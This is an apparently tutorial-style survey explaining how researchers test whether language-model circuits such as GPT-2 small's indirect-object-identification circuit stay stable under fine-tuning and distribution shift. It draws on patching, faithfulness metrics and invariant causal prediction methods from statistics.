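# Testing Whether a Language Model's Internal Mechanisms Stay Stable Under Fine-Tuning and Distribution Shift

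## What is an internal mechanism, and what would it mean for it to stay the same?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, searches the network for the parts that produce it, and tries to describe what those parts compute. The internal computation that produces a behaviour is that behaviour's mechanism.

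Most findings of this kind come from one model on one family of inputs. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that most deployed language models go through further training, while research on their internals mostly examines a single snapshot from the end of pre-training, the first long training run. Users also bring prompts that no researcher tried. Anyone who wants to rely on a finding needs to know whether the mechanism survives such changes. Survival also matters theoretically, because statisticians treat a relation that holds under many different conditions as evidence of a cause. Testing for it requires deciding what a mechanism consists of and which of its properties should persist.

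### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector begins a running total called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. Every layer computes something from the current total and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way for layers to pass information to later layers. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a logit for every possible next token, a score that is higher for more probable tokens.

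Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks both add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, then copies information from them to the token's position in proportion to the weights. Researchers say the head "attends to" the tokens with large weights. An MLP block applies a small nonlinear network to the stream at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is a standard test case in interpretability research, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

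Since all components add to the same stream, each one can in principle use the output of every earlier one. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. A circuit is a subgraph, meaning a subset of these nodes and edges, chosen because it reproduces most of the model's behaviour on a task.

### The running example: indirect object identification

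The best-studied circuit in a language model handles sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored GPT-2 small by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time.

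One way to solve the task is to list the names in the sentence (John, Mary, John), cross out the name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. The circuit processes the example sentence as follows.

1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "John" and write the position of that earlier occurrence into the stream. *Induction heads* supply the same information by a longer route. *Previous token heads* have already recorded, at the word "and", that "John" came just before it, and the induction heads match the second "John" to that record.
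2. At the final word "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up the information that this name is a repeat. Their output alters the weights of the heads in the next step, which then attend less to both occurrences of "John".
3. Also at "to", *name mover heads* attend to the names in the sentence. With "John" suppressed, the largest share of their attention falls on "Mary", and they copy that name into the stream, which raises its logit.

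Two other classes of head complicate this account. *Negative name mover heads* lower the correct name's logit, and Wang and colleagues could only guess why. Eight *backup name mover heads* take over the copying if the regular name movers are disabled. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three regular name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

### How researchers find the parts that matter

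The evidence for a circuit comes from interventions on a running model. The simplest is ablation, in which a researcher removes a component's contribution and measures how far performance drops. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the average output of earlier ones. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of sentences. Their reference sentences kept the same templates but contained three unrelated names. Averaging over them removes information that varies between sentences, such as which name appears, and keeps what is constant, such as the fact that the next word should be a name.

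Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's activation, meaning its output on the current input, with its activation on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. Applied to IOI, it uses the clean prompt above and a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", for which the answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the clean prompt, overwriting one head's output with the saved value and leaving the rest of the computation to proceed as usual. If the logit difference collapses, that head carried information that separates the two prompts. The researcher repeats this for every head. Path patching, a refinement of this method, overwrites the signal only along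 chosen paths, so that one component receives the altered signal while others receive the original. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the circuit backwards, first finding the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those.

Patching corrupted activations into a clean run shows which components the behaviour needs, while patching clean activations into a corrupted run shows which components are enough to restore it. Suppose two heads can each supply the name without the other. Corrupting one changes nothing, because the other still supplies the name, but restoring either one brings the answer back. Backup heads create this situation in real models, so a researcher who patches in only one direction may miss half of a redundant pair.

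Patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. With the prompts above, it misses the components that lead the model to expect a name, because both prompts call for one. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the results don't establish anything about prompts outside the distribution the researcher tested.

### Scoring a circuit

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they ablate everything outside it and see how much of the performance remains. The usual score is faithfulness, and a common definition, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use for their benchmark of interpretability methods, is

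faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance such as the average logit difference, G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the "empty circuit", the model with every component ablated. If the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 3.2, faithfulness is (3.2 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 2.7 / 3.0 = 0.9. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than the empty circuit. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) notes that scores can fall outside this range. A circuit that leaves out harmful components can outperform the full model and score above 1.

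Percentages from different papers are not comparable, however, because researchers define faithfulness in different ways. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. They calculated this from the gap between model and circuit, 0.46 out of 3.56, without subtracting an empty-circuit baseline. In the worked example, their method would give 3.2 / 3.5, or 91%, close to the formula's 0.9. But if the empty circuit had scored 2.0 instead of 0.5, the formula would give 0.8, while their method would still give 91%.

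The method of ablation matters even more. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then rescored the IOI circuit under several procedures. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole components; ablating edges instead, with the other choices unchanged, raised the median score well above 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave substantially higher scores than averaging first and then calculating the percentage.

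Some of these choices change what the score measures. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit must also include the machinery for working that out. Mean ablation keeps this information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Mueller and colleagues also note that some researchers want the components that help performance, while others want every component that affects it, including harmful ones like the negative name movers. A researcher testing stability must therefore use the same procedure to score the model before further training (the starting model) and after it (the tuned model). Otherwise, the change in the score may come from the procedure.

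A highly faithful circuit can also be missing parts. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For the worst sets, the gap reached 3.09 in logit difference, which is 87% of the model's original score. They also left the MLP blocks largely unexplained. The IOI circuit is therefore a well-supported but incomplete account of how GPT-2 small does most of the task on these templates.

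### Features and probes

A circuit of heads and MLP blocks shows where a computation happens. Researchers use features to describe what information passes through it. A feature is a direction (or a subspace of a few directions) in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept. Activation space is the space of all vectors that the stream or a component's output can form. In the IOI example, the stream's activation at "to" might be large along a particular direction when the repeated name came first in the sentence. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) judge that the evidence supports it for some concepts, but that in at least some models it does not hold for all concepts.

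A network may hold more features than its stream has dimensions, provided that few of them are active at once. To separate them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network that reconstructs the model's activations using only a few units from a very wide middle layer. Each unit gives one candidate direction for a feature. The reconstruction loses a good deal of information. In a test cited by Sharkey and colleagues, inserting an autoencoder with 16 million units into GPT-4 reduced the model's predictions to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The directions also depend on the data used to train the autoencoder, so two autoencoders trained on different data can give different directions for the same unchanged model.

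A probe starts with a concept the researcher has already chosen. The researcher labels a set of inputs for that concept, records the model's activations on them, and trains a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the labels from the activations. A linear probe therefore also identifies a direction. If the probe succeeds, this shows that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. For example, a probe might well detect in the residual stream that "Mary" is usually a woman's name, although the IOI algorithm doesn't use this fact. Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating a probe's result as a hypothesis to be confirmed by intervention.

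### What can change around a mechanism

Researchers who study stability compare environments, which are the conditions under which they collect their data. Two environments may differ in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or in its inputs. "Fine-tuning" covers several kinds of change to the weights:

- Supervised fine-tuning: the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers token by token.
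- Reinforcement learning: the model generates its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
- Preference optimisation: the developer supplies pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the other.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation): the developer freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices whose product is added to them. This restricts the form of the update and works with any of the training objectives above.
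- Distillation: the developer trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may have fewer layers and heads, in which case "the same head" has no meaning across the pair.

A change of prompt leaves the weights alone. Wang and colleagues tried one on GPT-2 small by inserting a sentence that mentions the recipient again. In one of their prompts, a short remark about Mary's day comes between the trip to the store and John's gift. Now both names occur twice. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name on 23% of prompts. When the inserted sentence repeated the giver's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%. A procedure that strikes out repeated names ought to fail in just this way, so the drop in performance is no sign that the mechanism has been replaced. (Wang and colleagues did not fully work out what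 happens inside the model on these prompts.)

Deploying a model in a new setting changes its inputs on a larger scale. With the same weights, the model may now receive an operator's standing instructions, conversations many pages long, or search results and the output of other software. Many properties of the input change at once, often with no record of which ones.

### Four senses of "the same mechanism"

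Researchers who report that a mechanism persisted, or that it changed, may have any of four things in mind.

The most literal kind of sameness is structural, meaning that the circuit keeps the same components and edges. The common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each with 60 in common have a similarity of 60 / 140, or 0.43, which sounds lower than "60% shared" but describes the same overlap.

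A circuit has the same function in two environments to the extent that it transfers from one to the other. To measure this, researchers find the circuit in the first environment, keep only its edges in the second, ablate the rest and measure faithfulness there. Rai and colleagues did this across variants of a task and compared the result with the score of a circuit discovered in the second environment. If that circuit scores 0.90 and the transferred one 0.85, the shortfall is 0.05. Researchers can test a probe similarly by training it on the starting model, running it unchanged on the tuned model and counting its errors.

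In a third, geometric sense, a mechanism stays the same if a concept still lies along the same direction in activation space. Researchers usually measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

Finally, two models may carry out the same algorithm. This is the hardest sense to test, because there is no agreed way to write down a network's algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) avoid this problem by altering the components outside each model's circuit, which yields variants that should run the same algorithm as the original. They then check whether a model's internal representations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model. The score is 0 if the model's own variant is always the closer match, and near 1, which counts as equivalent,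 if it is closer only about half the time. On IOI, models within the GPT-2 family and within Pythia, a suite of open models from the research group EleutherAI, scored 0.73 and 0.92 on average, against 0.13 across the two families. The measure also detects partial similarity. Among hand-built networks that check whether a list is a permutation, four that sort the list in different ways averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with two that count.

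A mechanism can stay the same in one of these senses while changing in another. Tigges and colleagues followed the IOI circuit through the pre-training of Pythia models, which saw 300 billion tokens. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens, then abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, and other heads took over. The measured importance of each step in the algorithm stayed steady, with no dramatic shift when individual heads dropped out. So the structure changed but, judging by those measurements, the algorithm did not. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted circuits with different edges for a copying task and found that they did the same job, which is one sign that a model need not have a unique circuit for a task.

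The directions a model uses to represent information can change while the rest of the mechanism stays the same. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior (they leave aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step). For example, if the first coordinate of a two-coordinate stream records whether a name is a repeat, a quarter turn moves that information to the second coordinate. Each head does what it did before, and the old circuit passes any transfer test. But a probe trained on the original stream still reads the first coordinate, which now holds unrelated information. Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce so clean a rotation because it starts from existing weights, but there is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to share axes.

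The reverse case, in which the parts stay the same but the computation changes, is harder to detect. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals about "John": which name to avoid, and which position in the sentence to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two with specially built sentences and found that position has the greater effect. A fine-tuned model could keep all 26 heads and every edge but rely on the name alone. On ordinary IOI sentences it would still answer "Mary", the edge overlap would be perfect, and the original circuit could score as well as before. Whether its algorithm is the same depends on the level of description, because the model still avoids the repeated name but uses a different signal to identify it. Only sentences in which the two signals conflict would reveal the change.

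## How can invariance across environments reveal causes?

Sentences in which the two signals conflict are informative because the signals usually occur together in ordinary sentences. Statisticians face the same problem when several variables predict an outcome, because more data from the same conditions may never show which of them causes it. If the conditions change, some of the relationships usually change too, and the variables whose relationship to the outcome stays the same are better candidates for causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned this idea into a statistical method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. They designed it for tables of measurements, such as gene activity levels or school records.

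### Why causal relations should stay the same

The method is based on structural equation models, which describe a system with one equation per variable. Each equation computes a variable from its direct causes, called its parents, and a random noise term that stands for everything else. In a model of a garden, a plant's height might depend on water and light, and the shade beneath it might depend on its height.

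The equations should be modular, meaning that replacing one leaves the others unchanged. Economists have called this property autonomy since the 1940s. If the gardener starts using a hose, the water supply no longer depends on rain, but the plant responds to water as before. Shade also predicts height, because taller plants cast more of it, but that relationship no longer holds once someone puts up an awning.

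ICP needs a target variable, Y, and a list of candidate predictors. It assumes that for some set of predictors S*, the equation

Y = g(X_S*, ε)

holds in every environment. Here X_S* stands for the predictors in the set. The function g is the same everywhere, and the noise ε always has the same distribution and is independent of those predictors. In other words, the distribution of Y given the predictors in S* does not depend on the environment.

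Peters and colleagues prove that Y's direct causes form such a set if no environment intervenes on Y and no unmeasured variable influences both Y and its causes. Environments may change the other variables in almost any way, such as fixing a variable at a chosen value, making it noisier or rewriting its equation. The researcher doesn't need to know which variables changed, only which environment each observation came from.

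### Testing every set of predictors

The algorithm has three steps.

1. For every subset S of the predictors, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that Y has the same relation to the predictors in S in every environment. For the empty set, this means that Y itself has the same distribution everywhere.
2. Keep the sets that the test does not reject at a chosen significance level α, such as 0.05.
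3. Report the variables that appear in all of the remaining sets.

For linear models, a quick version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data. It then checks whether the residuals (actual minus predicted values) have the same mean and variance in every environment.

With probability at least 1 − α, every variable in the output belongs to S*. This is because the test wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α. If it does not reject S*, then S* is one of the sets that the algorithm intersects, so the output contains only variables in S*.

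This limits false positives, but ICP may still miss some or all of the causes, so an empty output does not show that there are none.

### A worked example

Suppose that X1 is a cause of Y and X2 is an effect:

- X1 is normally distributed with mean zero.
- Y = X1 + noise of variance 1.
- X2 = Y + noise of variance 1.

The noise terms are normal and independent. The variance of X1 is 1 in environment A and 4 in environment B, and nothing else changes. A researcher who sees only the three columns of numbers wants to know what causes Y.

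If X1 has variance v, then Y has variance v + 1 and X2 has variance v + 2. The covariance of Y and X2 is v + 1, so the slope of Y on X2 is (v + 1) / (v + 2). This slope is 2/3 in A and 5/6 in B. The slope of Y on X1 is 1 in both.

When the regression uses both predictors, it only has to estimate the noise in Y, because X1's contribution is already known. The difference X2 − X1 equals that noise plus the noise in X2. The two noise terms have equal variance, so the best estimate of the noise in Y is half the difference. The prediction is therefore X1 + (X2 − X1)/2, or (X1 + X2)/2, whatever the variance of X1.

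| Predictors | Environment A | Environment B | Does the set survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of Y is 2 | Variance of Y is 5 | No |
| X1 | Slope 1, residual variance 1 | Slope 1, residual variance 1 | Yes |
| X2 | Slope 2/3, residual variance 2/3 | Slope 5/6, residual variance 5/6 | No |
| X1 and X2 | Slopes 1/2 and 1/2, residual variance 1/2 | Slopes 1/2 and 1/2, residual variance 1/2 | Yes |

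The surviving sets are {X1} and {X1, X2}. Their intersection is {X1}, the correct answer. (With finite data, the sample must be large enough for the test to detect the difference between 2/3 and 5/6.)

The intersection matters because {X1, X2} is invariant and predicts Y better than {X1} does, even though X2 is an effect of Y. A researcher who chose the most accurate invariant model would wrongly conclude that X2 helps cause Y.

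If the variance of X1 were 1 in both environments, each row of the table would have the same numbers for both. All four sets, including the empty set, would pass the invariance test, so their intersection would be empty. ICP therefore identifies no causes when the environments are identical, however strongly the variables are correlated.

### Which changes are informative

Which variable changes also matters. Suppose we compare A with a new environment C, in which X1 keeps its variance of 1 but the noise in X2 has variance 9. The distribution of Y is the same in A and C, so the empty set is invariant and ICP again reports no causes. C is still useful when combined with A and B. With noisier X2, the best prediction from both variables becomes 0.9 X1 + 0.1 X2, so {X1, X2} is no longer invariant. Across all three environments, only {X1} is invariant.

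Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, gives a general account of which sets survive. It needs two conditions, in addition to the rule against intervening on Y:

- Parent activation: the environments differ in such a way that every set missing at least one direct cause fails the test. Environments A and B achieve this by changing X1.
- Descendant activation: they differ in such a way that every set containing an effect of Y, direct or indirect, fails the test. Environment C does the remaining work here by changing X2.

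When both hold, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all of Y's direct causes and none of its effects. The direct causes are therefore the unique smallest invariant set, but larger sets can also be invariant. If the example also had a variable X0 that influences Y only through X1, {X0, X1} would be invariant across any collection of environments, because X0 adds no information about Y once X1 is known. Patel confirmed this in simulations with eight variables, where the test accepted between 92% and 100% of the sets formed by adding a harmless variable to the true causes.

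Changing every cause is not always enough to reveal the causes, because changes can cancel. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) explicitly requires that spurious predictors not exactly compensate for missing causes. Patel describes how a change can also disappear if Y levels off at high values of its inputs. A large shift in one cause can then push Y onto the plateau, where shifts in the other causes have no effect. In simulations where parent activation failed, the Jaccard similarity between ICP's output and the true causes fell from 0.41 to 0.03. ICP usually returned almost no variables rather than the wrong ones.

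The number of environments matters less than what differs between them. Peters and colleagues show that, in linear models with normal noise, two environments can be enough to identify all the causes of Y if the second disturbs every variable except Y by random amounts. Intervening separately on each of those variables also suffices.

Researchers can sometimes create environments by splitting an existing dataset. A random split is useless because both halves have the same distribution, and a split based on an effect of Y can destroy the invariance that ICP relies on. Peters and colleagues studied whether US pupils later earned a bachelor's degree. They split the records of 4,739 pupils by distance to the nearest four-year college, which was determined before the outcome. Of the 8,192 possible sets of predictors, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only test scores and whether the father lacked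 a college degree had confidence intervals that excluded zero once all the models that passed were taken into account.

### A test on yeast genes

Peters and colleagues could check their results for genes against experiments, which nobody could do for the school result. They used activity measurements for 6,170 yeast genes, taken from 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The ordinary samples formed one environment and the deletion strains formed the other. When looking for the causes of a gene's activity, they left out the strain that lacked that gene, because deleting it is an intervention on the target.

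They also held back the strains needed to check each answer. If ICP named gene A as a cause of gene B, they looked at the strain without gene A and counted the claim as correct if gene B's activity there fell in the top or bottom 1% of its usual range. Six of the eight ICP claims they could check this way were correct. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time. None of the four alternative methods they compared got more than two of its top eight right.

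Eight claims are very few for so large a dataset, and the success rate depended on the settings. In one variant of the test, loosening the requirement for model fit produced 21 claims, nine of them correct.

### Relations that are not linear

The same reasoning applies when Y depends nonlinearly on its causes. The researcher tests whether the whole distribution of Y, given the predictors in S, is the same in every environment, instead of comparing regression coefficients. Equivalently, once those predictors are known, knowing an observation's environment should add no information about Y.

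This is harder to test. Suppose that X1 ranges from 0 to 1 in one environment and from 5 to 6 in another. The two environments share no value of X1 at which to compare them, so a test may mistake the difference in X1 for a difference in how Y responds. Patel ran several tests on simulated data, using the true causes as the predictors so that every rejection was an error. The nominal error rate was 5%. On linear data, one plausible design rejected the true causes in 49% of runs and another rejected them in all runs. The design Patel adopted had error rates between 6% and 9%.

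Large differences between environments make non-causal relations easier to reject, but they can also make the test less reliable. This can undermine ICP's guarantee, which assumes that the test rarely rejects the true set of causes.

### The cost of searching

With p predictors there are 2^p sets to test. That is about a million sets for 20 predictors and about 2 × 10^43 for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. In the yeast study, Peters and colleagues first used a standard prediction method to choose ten candidates for each gene, then tested only sets of up to three, which left 176 sets per gene. This procedure misses any cause that the first stage discards.

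A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem altogether. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified version with two environments and linear relations, where the researcher already knows the exact variances and covariances, as if from infinite data. The paper proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of predictors has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both environments. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of predictors. The task remains NP-hard even when the environments differ enough to determine the right answer.

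Worst-case results do not rule out methods that work on easier cases. Gu and colleagues propose a regression that penalises each variable according to how much predictions vary across environments when the model includes it. A weak penalty gives the model that predicts the pooled data most accurately, and a strong one gives the causal model under additional assumptions.

In *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) assign each set a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it. The closer a single model comes to fitting all the environments as well as separate models do, the more probable the set. They prove that the probabilities converge faster when the environments differ more. An approximate version of their method ran on the yeast data without preselecting genes and predicted more accurately than the existing methods they tried. However,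 the probabilities depend on a statistical model and a prior, so they lack ICP's guarantee against false positives.

### Invariant risk minimisation

ICP also assumes that the columns of the dataset are meaningful variables. This fails for images, where no single pixel causes an animal to be a cow. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a classifier that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them, then fails on pictures of cows on a beach. If cows appear on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from another, that change is a clue that the background is unreliable. But using this clue requires first extracting variables such as "background" and "shape" from the pixels.

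Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to learn the right variables along with the prediction rule. It trains a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a predictor w, which turns the features into an answer. Writing R_e for the average loss in environment e, the objective is to

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, on condition that w minimises R_e(w∘Φ) in every environment e.

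The features should support accurate predictions, and the best way to use them should be the same in every environment. Background colour fails the second requirement because the best weight to give it depends on the country.

Solving this exactly is difficult, since every check of the condition is an optimisation problem in itself. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1. It lets Φ output the prediction directly, multiplies the result by a dummy number w fixed at 1, and minimises

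Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

The slope is zero if scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would not reduce the loss. The constant λ sets how much this matters relative to accuracy.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on a problem with two binary inputs and a label of +1 or −1. The "shape" input matches the label equally often in every environment, while the "colour" input matches it at different rates. In the table, ordinary training means minimising the average loss without any invariance condition. The loss is half the squared error, so a predictor that always answers 0 scores 0.5.

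| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the label | 75% | 90% |
| Colour matches, two training environments | 90% and 80% | 80% and 75% |
| Colour matches, test environment | 10% | 10% |
| Test loss, ordinary training | 0.985 | 0.28 |
| Test loss, exact IRM | 0.375 | 0.18 |
| Test loss, linear form of IRM behind IRMv1 | 0.375 | 0.38 |

In case 1, the linear form finds the same predictor as exact IRM, and both do far better than ordinary training. In case 2, the linear form does worse than ordinary training. Its predictions are ±0.96 when shape and colour agree and ±0.29 when they disagree, so it relies heavily on colour. The predictor still satisfies the slope condition in both training environments. It would do so at any rate of colour matching, including the 10% in the test, so adding more training environments of this kind does not help.

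Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found further problems when data mix invariant features with features whose relation to the label depends on the environment. When the mixing is linear, IRM recovers the right predictor only if there are more environments than dimensions of the changing features. Otherwise, its solution relies on the changing features. When the mixing is nonlinear, there is a predictor that nearly satisfies IRM's objective and looks almost ideal on the training data, yet has close to zero accuracy if the changing features later reverse their relation to the label. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved that IRM works under certain linear conditions, but acknowledged having no such guarantee for the nonlinear case.

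Even exact IRM does not always select causes, because it selects the most accurate invariant predictor. Given environments A and B from the worked example, it would choose (X1 + X2)/2, which is invariant across them and has an error variance of 1/2, compared with 1 for X1 alone. In environment C, where X2 is noisier, the error variance of this predictor rises to 2.5, while that of X1 alone stays at 1. ICP, by contrast, keeps only the variables that appear in every invariant set.

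### Recovering the whole causal graph

ICP looks for the causes of one target. In *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove that three environments (a base environment and two others) are enough to find every causal arrow among any number of variables, for almost any nonlinear functions.

Their proof uses the score, which measures how quickly the log-probability of the data changes as each variable changes. The score depends on the noise distributions and on the functions that connect the variables. The functions are the same in every environment, so subtracting the score in one environment from the score in another removes a term that depends only on them. If a variable causes none of the others, its entry in the difference is a term for its own noise multiplied by a factor that depends only on the functions. A third environment gives a second difference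 with the same factor, so dividing the variable's entry in one difference by its entry in the other cancels the factor. The resulting ratio depends only on that variable's own noise and is therefore independent of the other variables. An algorithm can search for a variable with this property, place it last in the causal order, remove it and repeat.

The result assumes that there are no causal loops or hidden common causes, that the noise values can be worked out from the observed data, and that variables are never independent by coincidence. It also requires the noise of every variable to change between environments, whereas ICP requires the noise in Y to stay the same. In Montagna and Locatello's result, the function that produces each variable is invariant, while in ICP the entire distribution of Y given its causes is invariant.

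They used simulated data, with 3,000 observations per environment, to test an algorithm based on the proof. They scored each inferred order by the share of true arrows it ruled out. The score was about 0.1 for three variables and 0.3 for twenty, while standard single-environment methods did no better than a random order. They describe the algorithm as a check on the theory rather than a serious tool for real data.

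### Why invariance is not enough

A relation can be invariant without being causal because no environment disturbed it. This is why X2 survived alongside X1 in environments A and B. Similarly, if 90% of cows stand on grass in every country a researcher samples, background colour will pass any test of invariance.

Hidden variables can make a non-cause look like a cause. Suppose electricity use depends on outdoor temperature, and the dataset contains a thermometer's readings but not the true temperature. Let temperature have a variance of 1 in one city and 4 in another, let electricity use rise by one unit per degree in both, and let the thermometer's error have a variance of 0.01. The slope of electricity use on the reading is 0.990 in the first city and 0.998 in the second, a difference too small to detect in most datasets. Using no predictors fails the invariance test, because electricity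 use varies more in the second city. ICP would therefore identify the reading as a cause, although warming the thermometer by hand would not change electricity use. Only an environment that changes the readings separately from the temperature would reveal the mistake.

Hidden variables can also make a real cause look unstable. Let X = H + N and Y = X + H + noise, where H is unobserved. If H has variance 1 and the variance of N rises from 1 to 4, the slope of Y on X falls from 1.5 to 1.2, even though the true effect of X is always 1. ICP rejects X and also rejects the empty set, so it finds no invariant set. For such cases, Peters and colleagues suggest a weaker test, which checks whether some coefficient γ gives Y − γX the same distribution in every environment. Here γ = 1 does. The test requires a search over possible coefficients because ordinary regression no longer finds the right one.

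The condition that no environment intervenes on the target can also fail. If an environment changes how Y responds to its causes, or merely makes Y noisier, the true set of causes is no longer invariant. Often every other set fails as well and ICP identifies no causes, but a set with the wrong variables may still pass. For cases where only a few environments intervene on Y, Peters and colleagues propose accepting a set if it is invariant after leaving out up to a fixed number of environments. This would help little if most environments changed Y's mechanism, as may happen when they are successive checkpoints of a network in training.

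## How would such a test be run on a network's internals?

Fine-tuning can alter any part of a network, including the part that turns internal signals into an answer, so ICP must be adapted before it can be used on networks. No published study appears to have run ICP itself on a circuit across a language model's checkpoints. The parts of the test described below come from published work on causal inference and interpretability, but nobody has yet tried this combination, or this way of interpreting the scores, on a real model. The numbers in the examples are invented.

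### From a table of measurements to a network

On the IOI task, the natural target for ICP is the logit difference. The predictors are the activations of candidate components, such as the 26 heads of the proposed circuit, and the environments are prompt distributions or model checkpoints. Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 1*, similarly matches features to causal variables, circuits to causal graphs and activation patching to interventions. Song also points out that the transformer's architecture already gives the graph of possible connections, which is an advantage over most causal research.

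An activation is a vector, while ICP in its simplest form expects one number per variable. One way to get a number is to measure how much each component directly adds to the logit difference. All components add to the same residual stream, and the model computes the logits from the final stream by a linear map. The logit difference is therefore the sum of these contributions (again leaving aside layer normalisation and constant terms). GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and an initial embedding of the text, which makes 157 contributions:

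Y = c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₅₇

A regression of Y on all 157 components would fit perfectly and give each one a coefficient of 1 in every environment, but this would be useless because it is true of any behaviour. A network has no noise term, since the weights and the prompt determine every activation. When a researcher tests only some of the components, the "noise" is whatever the others contribute. A useful test checks whether a small subset predicts the output, leaving a remainder that is small, unrelated to the subset and similarly distributed in every environment.

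Determinism causes a second problem. The complete residual stream after layer 5, at all token positions, determines the output, because the model computes everything after layer 5 from it. The same is true of the complete stream after layer 9. Both sets pass the invariance test on any collection of prompts, but they share no variables, so the intersection ICP returns is empty. Adding more prompts cannot help, because a prompt affects layer 9 only through layer 5.

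Patching can separate the two. If a researcher overwrites the stream after layer 7 with the stream from another prompt, the stream after layer 9 still determines the output, but the stream after layer 5 no longer does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the effect of patching a set of components S on a prompt x as

s_S(x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S patched))

where f is the model and M is a measure of its output, such as the logit difference. Since the researcher can calculate this for every prompt, each environment yields a whole distribution of effects to compare with the others.

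ICP finds causes by looking for invariant relations. A researcher who can patch a network can work in the opposite order, identifying causes directly and then testing whether their effects stay the same in other environments. A single patching result doesn't show whether they do, because it covers only one model and one set of prompts.

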